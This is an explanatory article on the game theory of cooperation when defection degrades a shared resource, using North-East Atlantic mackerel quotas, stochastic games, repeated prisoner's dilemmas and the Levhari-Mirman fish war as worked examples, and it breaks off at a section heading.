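# Cooperation when defection damages the shared resources behind future payoffs

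## What is the problem, and what does it take from game theory?

Two fishing fleets share one stock of fish. If either takes more this year than the stock can replace, fewer fish remain to breed, and both fleets catch less in later years. The fleet that overfished keeps all of its extra catch but bears only part of the loss. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists have long studied how people in this position manage to cooperate, but they usually assume that each round of play offers the same rewards as the one before. In a fishery, next year's rewards depend on what the fleets do this year. The same is true of groundwater, trust between negotiating parties, and the safety of a technology that several firms are hurrying to build.

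The damage that defection does to shared resources could make players more or less likely to cooperate. A fleet that knows overfishing will shrink its own later catches has an extra reason to hold back. But if it expects the other fleet to deplete the fishery anyway, it has a reason to catch the fish first.

The mackerel of the north-east Atlantic are a real case, though with more than two fleets. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises how much mackerel the region can take without running the stock down, and the coastal states then set quotas. Since 2010 those quotas have averaged 39% above the advice, according to The Independent's *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse* (2025). For 2025 ICES advised a limit of 576,958 tonnes and its scientists expected a catch of 755,143. For 2026 they advised 174,357.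 The Marine Stewardship Council, in *Makrele, Altanto-Skandischer Hering und Blauer Wittling unter doppeltem Druck* (2026), traces the excess to a quarrel over shares: the states have never agreed how to divide the recommended total, so each sets its own quota and the quotas add up to too much. (The Council certifies sustainable fisheries and campaigns for them, so it is not a neutral party, but the catch figures it cites come from ICES.)

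### The game with fixed payoffs

The standard model leaves the damage out. Suppose the stock recovers fully every winter whatever the fleets do, and that each season a fleet either keeps to an agreed catch (it cooperates) or exceeds it (it defects). Its profit for the season, in some convenient unit, depends on both fleets' choices:

| | Other fleet cooperates | Other fleet defects |
|---|---|---|
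| This fleet cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| This fleet defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T stands for the temptation to defect, R for the reward for mutual cooperation, P for the punishment for mutual defection and S for the "sucker's payoff". Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Theorists often also require that 2R exceed T + S (6 against 5 here), so that the players can't do better by taking turns defecting. A fleet earns more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). So if the fleets meet for a single season, both defect and each earns 1, when each could have earned 3.

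Game theorists call this single-season game the stage game. If the fleets play it year after year, each can respond next year to overfishing this year, so cheating can reduce a fleet's future profits. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a profit of 3 next year counts as 2.7 today, and the same profit in two years counts as 2.43. A low δ may mean that the players are impatient or that they doubt there will be a next round. Laboratory experiments usually create the second condition by ending the game at random after each round with probability 1 − δ.

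Now suppose the other fleet follows grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until the first defection and from then on defects for ever. A fleet facing this strategy can cooperate every year and earn 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Or it can defect at once, for 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

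Multiplying through by 1 − δ turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, δ ≥ 1/2. With letters in place of the numbers, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Cheating gains a fleet 2 units now and loses it 2 units in every later year. At δ = 1/2, those losses are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on today, which add up to 2, exactly the gain from cheating. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the same threshold in a different notation. They also point out that grim trigger is the strongest punishment available, so if it can't sustain permanent cooperation between the two fleets, no other strategy in this game can.

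A discount factor of one half is a low threshold when each round lasts a year. A fleet that valued next year's profit at half of this year's would be willing to borrow at 100% interest. Fishing companies and ministries are presumably more patient than that, yet the mackerel states still overfish. One reason may be that real payoffs look nothing like 5, 3, 1 and 0. Another is that the threshold only marks where cooperation becomes possible. Defection by both fleets every year is also an equilibrium at any δ, since neither gains by cooperating alone. If players are patient enough, nearly every outcome between constant defection and full cooperation can also be an equilibrium, a result known as the folk theorem.

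Laboratory evidence supports this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 subjects who each played a series of games. By their seventh game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round in treatments where δ was high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, against 14% in treatments where δ was too low. Even in the favourable treatments, then, about half the subjects defected from the start.

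Doubt about the partner seems to explain a good part of this. The derivation above assumed that the other fleet follows grim trigger, so it did not use S, the payoff of a fleet that cooperates while the other cheats. Suppose instead that a fleet thinks its partner is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect every year. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating is then at least as good as defecting only if δ is at least 0.6. If δ were exactly 1/2, the fleet would have to be certain that its partner follows grim trigger. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when it is the better choice under these even odds. In the pooled experiments, risk dominance did not guarantee much cooperation. Rates were high only where cooperation remained the better choice under considerably more doubt about the partner.

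### Threats that players would carry out

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. In a repeated game, this definition is too weak because it allows threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out. Suppose one fishing fleet threatens to dynamite the spawning grounds if the other ever overfishes. If the other fleet believes this, it doesn't overfish, and the first fleet never has to act on the threat. But if the other fleet did overfish, the first would not want to use the dynamite, because that would ruin both fleets.

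A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules such bluffs out. It is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating after *any* history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. If two fleets both follow grim trigger, their strategies form such an equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/2. After a defection, each fleet expects the other to defect forever, so defecting earns it 1 a year and cooperating earns 0. Each fleet therefore prefers to carry out the punishment, which makes the threat credible.

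### Adding the fish

In the fixed-payoff game, mutual defection doesn't reduce the fish stock, so two fleets that start cooperating after a decade of defection immediately earn 3 each again. With real overfishing, there may be too few fish left for them to earn that much, even if they cooperate.

To model this, theorists add a state: the current condition of the shared resource, which fixes the payoffs available this round. For mackerel the natural candidate is the mass of adult fish that can spawn. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games of this kind, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game has five parts, which Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, set out as follows (the fishing examples are added):

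- the players, in this case the two fleets;
- the possible states, say a healthy stock and a depleted one;
- the actions open to each player in each state, such as keeping to the agreed catch or exceeding it;
- a transition rule, which gives the chance of each possible next state once the present state and the players' actions are known;
- the payoffs for every combination of state and actions.

Defection then causes degradation, which is a move to a worse state. The move may be certain, as in one version of the model by Hilbe and colleagues, where players reach the more valuable of two games only if everyone cooperated in the previous round. Or defection may only make a bad year more likely. Mackerel are closer to this second case, because the species responds to sea temperature and other conditions as well as to fishing, so the same catch can leave different stocks behind. The state can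 also improve. According to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*, ICES raised its recommended catch for 2027 by 102%, to 352,938 tonnes, after the spawning stock rose back above its critical threshold.

A stochastic game with only one state is an ordinary repeated game, because the transition rule can't change the payoffs from one round to the next. The threshold of 1/2 is therefore also a result about stochastic games, for the case where nobody can damage the resource.

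Shapley proved that an equilibrium exists for two players in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Such players have nothing to cooperate about, so his result does not cover the fishery. Fink later extended the proof to any number of players whose interests overlap only in part, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. Fisheries then became one of the standard applications.

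### Responding to the stock or to the culprit

Once there is a state, a player can react to the condition of the resource or to the record of who did what. A Markov strategy uses only the condition of the resource. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define it informally as a strategy that depends only on those past events that matter for payoffs. If a warm winter and a cheating neighbour leave the same number of fish in the sea, a fleet with a Markov strategy behaves the same way after either. A Markov-perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a Markov strategy.

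The plain prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so a Markov strategy can't vary with anything that has happened. This rules out grim trigger, which depends entirely on whether someone has defected. In the only Markov-perfect equilibrium, both fleets defect every year, however patient they are. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state more generally that restricting players to Markov strategies essentially eliminates the effect of punishments.

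In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, players ignore who cheated them in the past. This restriction is useful when the resource can degrade, because it separates restraint that comes from fear of the damage from restraint that depends on retaliation. If fleets hold back in a Markov-perfect equilibrium, fear of the damage is enough to explain it, but if they hold back only in some other subgame-perfect equilibrium, retaliation explains at least part of it. A fish stock that collapses for good after one bad season might deter overfishing between fleets that never punish anyone, depending on how much there is to lose and how soon.

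### Commons and public goods

Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep users out and every fish that one fleet takes is a fish that the others can't. It is also hard to keep users out of a public good, but one person's use leaves as much as before for everyone else. The ICES advice is an example, since Norway can read it without using up any of it for Iceland. People usually take too much from a common-pool resource, while public goods often have too few people paying for them. Both categories apply to a fishery, because restraint by one fleet preserves the stock for all of them and so works like a contribution to a public good.

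Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) made the problem of overuse famous with the example of herders on an open pasture who each add animals until they ruin the grazing for everyone. According to Wikipedia's *Tragedy of the commons*, Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) gives examples of local communities that looked after shared resources without top-down regulation.

### What it means for behaviour to sustain cooperation

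The simplest way to remove the prisoner's dilemma is to change the payoffs. If a government fined a fleet 3 units each time it overfished, defecting would earn 2 against a cooperating partner and −2 against a defecting one, while cooperating would still earn 3 and 0. Each fleet would then earn more by cooperating whatever the other did, so neither would need a long memory, a high δ, or any beliefs about the other.

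Without an outside authority to set rewards and penalties, cooperation depends on how players respond to each other and how their conduct changes the state of the game. Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, asked when cooperation arises among self-interested players without a central authority. In his model, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, only the players' responses could sustain it. In a stochastic game, changes in the state can also help. Hilbe and colleagues say that defectors in such a game lose twice, because their partners may stop cooperating with them and everyone moves to a game with lower payoffs.

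Real cases can be hard to classify. Russia raised its own mackerel quota for 2026 to 67,548 tonnes. The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, through which the region's states manage their fisheries, responded by limiting Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes from 28 August, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* (2026). The EU, the UK and Iceland also planned to close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the limit. No government stands above these states, so this is a case of players responding to another player, although they acted through a standing commission with its own rules. The states that punished Russia had not shown much restraint either. Russia's quota was 22.5% of the total allowable catch, which implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes, while scientists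 had advised 174,357.

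## When does damage from defection make cooperation easier to sustain?

For the two fleets with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger needed a discount factor of at least 0.50 when the stock recovered every winter. Suppose instead that one season of overfishing by either fleet leaves both with a permanently poorer fishery, where every payoff is 1 unit lower (4, 2, 0 and −1). The poorer fishery is still a prisoner's dilemma, so after a defection both fleets still prefer to carry out grim trigger's threat. But mutual defection now gives each fleet 0 a year instead of 1.

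A fleet that cheats therefore earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5,

which gives δ ≥ 0.40. Cheating still gains a fleet 2 units, but it now costs 3 units in every later year rather than 2, so less patient fleets can sustain cooperation.

Overfishing may take a while to show in the catch. If the poorer payoffs arrive one season late, the cheat earns 5, then 1, then nothing. The condition becomes 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ, or δ² + 4δ − 2 ≥ 0, and the threshold is √6 − 2, about 0.45. So a lag of one season removes half of the improvement. A lag of five seasons removes nearly all of it, and the threshold is back at 0.496. Fleets this close to the threshold are impatient, and a loss six years away means almost nothing to them. (A fleet with δ = 0.95 would care a good deal about that loss, but it is patient enough to cooperate anyway.)

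### Damage that adds nothing

Much of the theory uses a simpler prisoner's dilemma called the donation game. A player who cooperates gives up c so that the other player gains b, where b > c. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and the grim-trigger threshold (T − R)/(T − P) is c/b.

Now suppose defection permanently lowers the benefit in this game from b₁ to b₂. A player who cheats on a grim-trigger partner collects b₁ once, and then both players defect forever and earn 0, as they would without the damage. The threshold therefore stays at c/b₁, however large the damage is.

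Damage deters a defector only if it takes away something the defector would otherwise have kept receiving. In the fishery, that was the 1 unit a year from mutual defection. In the donation game, all the value comes from cooperation, so two players who never cooperate again receive nothing whether or not the resource is damaged. Degradation therefore matters in this game only if somebody still cooperates after the defection.

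### A strategy that resumes cooperation

Damage from defection makes cooperation easier to sustain in the model by Hilbe and colleagues. They simulated a population of 100 players, each with a "memory-one" strategy, a rule that decides whether to cooperate based on the current state and what both players did in the previous round. Every player plays an endless donation game with every other player, and its payoff is the average per round, with no discounting. In one move out of a thousand, a player does the opposite of what its rule prescribes. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with that of another player chosen at random, and the higher the other's payoff is relative to its own, the more likely it is to copy the other's rule. Occasionally, a player tries a random rule instead.

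The cost of cooperating was 1, and the benefit was 2 in the better game and 1.2 in the worse one. Pairs played the better game only if both had cooperated in the previous round. Under this rule the population moved quickly towards full cooperation, whereas populations that always played the same game mostly defected, even if it was the better one.

The strategy that took over was win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did different things. Two players who use it recover from a slip within two rounds. Grim trigger doesn't explain the result, because in an endless game with occasional slips it eventually locks both players into defection.

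Suppose two such players have been cooperating, and one of them defects once and then goes back to the rule. With a fixed benefit b, the defector earns b in the first round. Because the players' moves differed, both defect in the second round and earn 0. Their moves then matched, so both cooperate again in the third round. The defector earns b over the first two rounds, compared with 2(b − c) from steady cooperation, and so gains nothing by defecting if 2(b − c) ≥ b, that is, if b ≥ 2c.

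When defection degrades the game, recovery takes a round longer:

| Round | Steady cooperation | After one defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b₁ − c | b₁ (better game, only the partner cooperates) |
| 2 | b₁ − c | 0 (worse game, both defect) |
| 3 | b₁ − c | b₂ − c (worse game, both cooperate) |
| 4 and later | b₁ − c | b₁ − c (better game, both cooperate) |

Cheating now fails to pay if 3(b₁ − c) ≥ b₁ + b₂ − c, which simplifies to

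2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

The left-hand side equals b₁ plus the gap between the two benefits, so the condition is easier to meet than b₁ ≥ 2c. With c = 1 and b₂ = 1.2, a benefit of 1.6 in the better game is enough, compared with 2 in the fixed game. At b₁ = 1.8, three rounds of steady cooperation give a player 2.4 in total. A single defection gives 2.6 over those rounds if the game stays the same, but only 2.0 if it degrades.

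The second round in the table also shows why the state that follows a defection by one player alone is irrelevant. Both players defect in that round, and each gets 0 from mutual defection in either game. The state that follows mutual defection does matter, because the two players start cooperating again in that state.

### Which forms of damage work

The next game could depend on the players' last moves in other ways. If there are two games, and the next one depends only on whether two, one or no players cooperated, there are eight possible rules. Hilbe and colleagues simulated all eight with the same payoffs. Each row below covers two rules, which differ only in which game follows when exactly one player defects.

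| Game after both cooperate | Game after both defect | Win-stay lose-shift holds if | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Worse | 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c | High |
| Better | Better | b₁ ≥ 2c | Low |
| Worse | Worse | b₂ ≥ 2c | Low |
| Worse | Better | 2b₂ − b₁ ≥ 2c | Low |

Under six of the eight rules, the players spent most of their time in the better game, but under four of those six they got there by defecting. A resource in a good state is therefore weak evidence of cooperation. When the researchers raised b₁ towards 3, the rules in the second row also produced almost full cooperation, as their condition predicts, but the rules in the last two rows never did.

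They then turned to groups of four and to the speed of the damage. In a public goods game each player may put 1 unit into a pot, which grows by some factor and goes in equal shares to all four, including those who put nothing in. After a round with four contributors the factor was always 1.6. What it was after rounds with fewer contributors varied between four versions of the game:

| Damage | Factor after 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 contributors | Cooperation | Average payoff |
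|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 0.537 |
| Gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% | 0.459 |
| Delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% | 0.401 |
| None | 1.6 throughout | 15% | 0.089 |

("Delayed" here means that the damage waits until everyone has defected, which is different from the lag of one season in the fishery.)

The group whose resource could never decline cooperated least and earned least. Arithmetic with the same numbers helps explain why. When all four players contribute, each earns 0.6 a round. If one withholds, it earns 1.2 that round. Under win-stay lose-shift, all four then defect and earn 0 in the next round, and all contribute again in the round after. If the multiplication factor is still 1.6, the defector has earned 1.8 over the three rounds, the same as if it had contributed throughout, so the strategy gives no real protection against defection. If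 the factor has dropped to 1, the third round pays 0 instead of 0.6, and the defector ends up with 1.2. All three versions with damage share this penalty. Immediate damage did best of the three. The researchers' explanation is that any departure from full cooperation takes the group straight to the least valuable game.

When damage built up over several rounds, the ranking was the same but the differences were smaller. This was tested in a two-player game with three states, where mutual defection moves play one step down and mutual cooperation moves it one step up. The cooperation rate was 62.8% when damage was immediate, 57.0% when it was gradual, 52.6% when it was delayed and 45.3% when there was none. In this version, the benefit fell only from 1.8 to 1.4, so the damage was milder as well as slower.

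How hard should it be to get back to the better game? Hilbe and colleagues varied the probability q that mutual cooperation in the worse game restores the better one, with benefits of 1.9 and 1.4. Cooperation was highest at intermediate values. Players who cooperate in the worse game wait 1/q rounds on average, and each of those rounds costs them b₁ − b₂. At q = 1 a defection costs half a unit in this way, and at q = 1/4 it costs two. But an accidental slip costs just as much. At q = 0 the first slip leaves the pair in the worse game for ever, where a benefit of 1.4 is too small for win-stay lose-shift to hold. (Whether players can find their way back after real damage is a longer story, and a later section takes it up.)

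In the most drastic version, defection can end the game altogether. Each round in which somebody defects carries a probability q of moving both players to a state where nobody earns anything again. A player who defects once saves c and risks the whole future stream of b − c. Even against a partner who cooperates unconditionally, defecting doesn't pay if

q ≥ c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c)).

With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, cooperation can be sustained if the chance q that a defection ends the game is at least one in nine. Fear of the damage is enough by itself, so nobody has to retaliate or even remember who did what. In the simulations, which used δ = 0.999, average payoffs were highest for a small positive q. A larger q made players more cooperative, but mistakes also ended more of the games.

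### Players who never retaliate, on a network

Hilbe and colleagues show that cooperators die out in a mixed population if players judge a move only by its present payoff and each state is a prisoner's dilemma, even when defection can cause damage. Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, show that cooperation can survive on a network, even if players have no memory. Each player always cooperates or always defects, and plays a separate donation game with each neighbour. Each game can improve or degrade depending on how that pair behaved. At every step a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to replace it with a copy of themselves, with a slight advantage for those who earn more.

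If everyone has k neighbours and the games never change, selection favours cooperation when b/c > k. ("Favours" means that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. It doesn't mean that either is likely.) In a well-connected society this is a very demanding condition. One study of a French high school found that students had 36 contacts each on average, so a good turn would have to be worth more than 36 times its cost. If only mutual cooperation leads to the better game, the condition falls to

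b₁/c > k − ((k − 1)/2) × (b₁ − b₂)/c.

With 100 neighbours, c = 1 and a difference of 1 between the two benefits, the critical ratio drops from 100 to 50.5. The same difference would lower the school's critical ratio from 36 to 18.5. A small difference adds up because the damage occurs with each neighbour that defects, and there are many neighbours.

Su and colleagues also examined all eight rules. They found that on the network, the state after a one-sided defection is decisive and the state after mutual defection has no effect, the reverse of the earlier finding on this point. If mutual cooperation leads to the better game and one-sided defection to the worse, the critical ratio is 50.5. It stays at 100 if both lead to the better game, is 101 if both lead to the worse, and rises to 150.5 if mutual cooperation leads to the worse game and one-sided defection to the better.

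The two results are consistent because, in each model, damage helps sustain cooperation if it occurs where a defector would still profit from someone's cooperation. An unconditional cooperator keeps helping a neighbour who defects, so the worse game reduces what that neighbour can gain. Two unconditional defectors give each other nothing in either game. Win-stay lose-shift players, by contrast, both defect right after a one-sided defection and cooperate again only after a round of mutual defection.

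Whether damage from defection makes cooperation easier to sustain also depends on the game. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to networks of any shape. On a network where a few members have very many neighbours, the critical ratio in the donation game fell from about 9.92 to 6.84 when the two benefits differed by 1. The same kind of damage raised the threshold in public goods games between pairs and in the snowdrift game, which is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each of whom would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. On one family of networks, the snowdrift threshold rose from 1.13 to 1.52. Damage also lowered the donation game threshold and raised the snowdrift threshold in social networks recorded among macaques, beetles and the members of a karate club.

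A likely reason is that in these other games a lone cooperator shares in the benefit it produces. When a one-sided defection shrinks that benefit, both players lose, whereas in the donation game only the defector does. Part of the result also depends on the comparison used. Zhang and colleagues compared how well a lone cooperator does with how well it would do if payoffs made no difference. When they compared it with a lone defector instead, as the earlier network study had done, damage in the snowdrift game neither helped nor hindered cooperation. They also found that damage that raises the cost of cooperating, rather than lowering its benefit, hinders cooperation even in the donation game.

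This result is discouraging for a fishery, because a fleet that holds back leaves fish for itself as well as for its rivals. But the network formulas assume that players act unconditionally and that payoffs barely affect which strategies spread, and these assumptions hardly fit two fleets bargaining over quotas. Reciprocating players did benefit from damage in the four-player public goods game above.

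### Whether players need to know the state

All the memory-one players above could see which game they were in. For many resources, learning the current state takes something like an ICES stock assessment. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compared populations that knew the state with populations that didn't, and found that knowing it usually helps cooperation, with a few exceptions.

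In the first example, any defection in the better game sends both players to the worse one for a single round, after which they return whatever they do. Cooperation gives a benefit of b₁ = 1.8 in the better game and b₂ = 1.3 in the worse one, at a cost of c = 1. Players who can't see which game they are in use ordinary win-stay lose-shift. After a defection, they both defect for their round in the worse game and resume cooperating when they are back in the better one. The lower benefit therefore never affects their payoffs, and the condition for sustaining cooperation is still b₁ > 2c, which fails here, so the population mostly defects. Players who can see the game use a variant of the strategy. After a defection, they defect for a round in the worse game, defect again in the better one, and resume cooperating only when this sends them back to the worse game. A player who cheats then earns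 2.1 over four rounds (1.8, 0, 0 and 0.3), compared with 3.2 from steady cooperation. This variant is an equilibrium when 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, which holds here, and the population cooperates.

The ranking reverses under a slightly different rule, in which players leave the worse game only when at least one of them cooperates. Ordinary win-stay lose-shift then meets the condition 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c without knowledge of the state. Populations cooperate a great deal either way, but somewhat more when players don't know the state. Knowing it gives players many slightly different strategies that do about equally well, so the population can drift among them until it reaches one that defectors can exploit. Kleshnina and colleagues found this in a model where strategies evolve by trial and imitation, so it doesn't imply that a fishing fleet that reasons about its position should stop counting fish.

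### How far the assumptions carry the result

The claim that damage can produce cooperation where no fixed game would applies only to long games. When Hilbe and colleagues varied the discount factor, they found substantial cooperation between about 0.9 and 0.99 in all three settings, including the two without any damage. The most common strategy in that range was grim trigger, which works well enough if the game is likely to end before anyone makes a mistake. Cooperation needed the threat of a worse game only above that range. With one mistake per thousand moves, the claim therefore applies to relationships that last many hundreds of rounds. It doesn't apply to a fishery that sets quotas once a year and discounts at 5%, because its discount factor is only about 0.95.

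Discounting also makes win-stay lose-shift harder to sustain. The condition with a discount factor is

δ(1 + δ)b₁ − δ²b₂ ≥ (1 + δ)c.

(The published supplement prints 1 − δ for the first 1 + δ in its two-player version, which contradicts the general condition just before it.) With benefits of 1.8 and 1.2 and a cost of 1, players need δ ≥ 0.79, compared with only 0.56 under grim trigger. The more forgiving strategy requires more patience because its punishment is short.

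Cooperation remained easier to sustain in the degrading game at error rates of up to about one move in ten. At higher error rates, players could no longer target their punishments, and defectors took over.

The limit to one round of memory is more serious, because states and officials who negotiate over a resource can remember more than one round. Suppose players answer a defection with two rounds of mutual defection instead of one. In a fixed donation game, a cheater then gains b over three rounds, while a cooperator gains 3(b − c), so cooperation holds if b ≥ 1.5c. A benefit of 1.8 is more than enough, even without damage. When cooperation fails in simulations of a fixed game, the result shows only that players who use simple strategies and imitate each other don't reach it. The folk theorem implies that cooperation is still possible if the players are patient enough.

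Another assumption is that the damage falls on both players alike. Hilbe and colleagues give a counterexample in which it falls on only one. Two players start in a donation game. If exactly one of them defects, play moves permanently to a state in which the defector receives b in every round and the other player loses c, whatever either does. Each player therefore wants to defect first, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, however patient the players are.

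## When does a shrinking resource make players take more of it?

A fleet that leaves a tonne of fish in the sea gives up the whole tonne, but its rival can catch part of what grows from it. This problem is hard to see in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player can only cooperate or defect. In a real fishery, each fleet chooses how much to take, and its rival can catch what it leaves.

### The great fish war

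Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, built the standard model of this situation. Two fleets share a stock x. Each season they catch c₁ and c₂, and the fish they leave grow into the next season's stock:

next stock = (x − c₁ − c₂)^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose α = 0.5 and x is in millions of tonnes. An unfished stock then settles at 1 million tonnes. If the fleets leave 250,000 tonnes, the stock grows to 500,000 (the square root of 0.25 is 0.5). A fleet's payoff for the season is the logarithm of its catch, so a 1% larger catch adds the same amount to its payoff whether the catch is big or small.

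Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, solve the endless version of this game with calculus, but a shorter argument gives the same answers. If the fleets take fixed shares of the stock, 1% more fish now means catches that are 1% larger this season, α% larger next season, α²% larger the season after, and so on. Weighted by the discount factor δ, these gains add up to

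A = 1 + αδ + (αδ)² + … = 1/(1 − αδ).

Now suppose a single manager leaves a share s of the stock and divides the catch equally among the fleets. A larger s lowers each fleet's payoff this season through the term log(1 − s) and raises its later payoffs through the term αδA log s. The sum of these two terms is greatest when s/(1 − s) = αδA, which gives s = αδ.

If the fleets decide separately, each takes the other's rule as given. Say the rival always takes a share λ of the stock. The fleet then has (1 − λ)x to divide between its own catch and the sea, and by the same calculation it does best to leave αδ of that amount and catch the rest. When both fleets do this, λ = (1 − αδ)(1 − λ). Each therefore takes (1 − αδ)/(2 − αδ) of the stock, and together they leave

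αδ/(2 − αδ).

Both rules depend only on the stock, so this is a Markov-perfect equilibrium.

With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, joint management leaves 45% of the stock each season and competition leaves 29%. The stock settles at 450,000 tonnes under joint management and 290,000 under competition. These figures match the shares only because α is 0.5. In general, the stock settles at s^(α/(1−α)), where s is the share left each season. Each competing fleet eventually catches 103,000 tonnes a season, compared with 124,000 under joint management, even though it takes a larger share of the fish.

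Patience doesn't prevent overfishing. As δ approaches 1, two competing fleets leave only 33% of the stock, compared with 50% under joint management. Adding more fleets lowers the share left. With n fleets, the same steps give αδ/(n − (n − 1)αδ), so five fleets with δ = 0.9 leave 14%.

However, the two fleets together take the same share of the stock, 71%, whether it is large or small. They overfish at every stock level because each knows that the other will take some of whatever it leaves.

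### How the rival's reaction causes the overuse

Amir and Nannerup compare this equilibrium with one in which both fleets commit at the start to how many tonnes they will catch in each future season. The fleets then leave αδ of the stock, as a single manager would. The fish grow as before, and each fleet still cares only about its own catch. But a rival bound to a fixed tonnage can't take more when the stock is larger, so a fleet that leaves a tonne gets everything that grows from it.

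In the fish war, by contrast, the rival takes 35% of whatever it finds, so the more fish a fleet leaves, the larger its rival's next catch.

Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could use this result by asking each fleet for a catch plan over a fixed period and penalising departures from it. No fleet would gain by breaking its plan while the others kept to theirs, so they expect such a scheme to need less monitoring than quotas. The scheme depends on fairly special conditions. The fleets must not affect each other through the price of fish, and the stock must grow predictably. Mackerel stocks do not grow predictably.

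Whether the resource survives can depend on which of these games the fleets play. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that multiplies by a constant factor each season. With δ = 0.9, joint management lets it grow if the factor is above 1.11, but under competition it needs to be above 1.22. Between those two values, a stock that would have grown without limit under joint management dwindles to nothing. (Their text attaches the two limits to the wrong cases, but the strategies they derive give this order.)

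### What threats based on past conduct add

The fleets in the fish war do not consider why the stock is low. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game: The Cold Fish War*, Cave (1987) lets them remember past catches. They agree on how much to catch, and if either fleet breaks the agreement, both return permanently to the competitive equilibrium.

Suppose the fleets manage the stock jointly, each taking 27.5% of it, until one of them cheats. Its best catch is then 40% of the stock. The table gives the cheating fleet's catch in thousands of tonnes, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 as before.

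| Season | Nobody cheats | Partner goes on taking 27.5% | Partner retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 179 | 179 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 | 136 |
| 3 | 124 | 141 | 118 |
| 4 | 124 | 135 | 110 |
| Long run | 124 | 130 | 103 |

If the partner doesn't retaliate, the damage to the stock isn't enough to deter cheating. The cheat's catch falls as the stock shrinks but never drops below what it would have caught honestly. The partner bears the loss, as its catch falls from 124,000 tonnes to 90,000. If the partner retaliates, the cheat is behind where honesty would have left it from the third season onwards, and at δ = 0.9 it loses overall by cheating.

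The retaliation is just fishing harder. It hurts the cheat because the two fleets are then competing for a shrinking stock. If the stock couldn't shrink, both could take 35% of it every season and be better off than under the agreement. So in this model, the possibility of damaging the stock deters cheating when each player responds to what the other does. When players respond only to the size of the stock, each expects the other to take part of whatever it leaves, and the same possibility of damage is associated with faster extraction.

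Cave's threat can sustain full joint management if

δ log(2 − αδ) ≥ δ(1 − α) log 2 + (1 − δ) log(1 + αδ).

(Amir and Nannerup print 1 − αδ in the last term, but the condition they derive it from gives 1 + αδ.) At α = 0.5, δ must be about 0.55 or more. The size of the stock doesn't appear in the condition, so fleets that can cooperate over a large stock can also cooperate over a small one.

That is peculiar to this model. In other models of a shared asset, threats can sustain efficient restraint only if the stock starts above a certain level. If the stock starts slightly below that level, there can be an equilibrium in which the players take too much at first, but slowly enough that the stock still grows, and switch to efficient restraint once it reaches that level.

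The fleets might not carry out the threat, because after a defection both would gain by dropping the punishment and resuming the agreement. A fleet that expects this is less deterred from cheating. Cave therefore looked for agreements that hold up even when the fleets can renegotiate. Cave concludes that threats can still leave the fleets better off than competition would, but that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation is possible.

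The number of players may matter too, though it has little effect in the fish war. The threshold for δ rises only from 0.55 with two fleets to 0.60 with five, because more competitors also make the punishment harsher. But Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, allowed for the cost of fishing and found that, for fish that move freely, threats support cooperation among only a fairly small number of users at reasonable discount rates. That number is sensitive to costs.

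Retaliation also requires each fleet to know how much the other caught. In the fish war, a fleet can work this out from the stock and its own catch, but it can't be sure if growth varies with the weather. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* examines the case where users can't see how much the others take.

### When the stock itself can carry the threat

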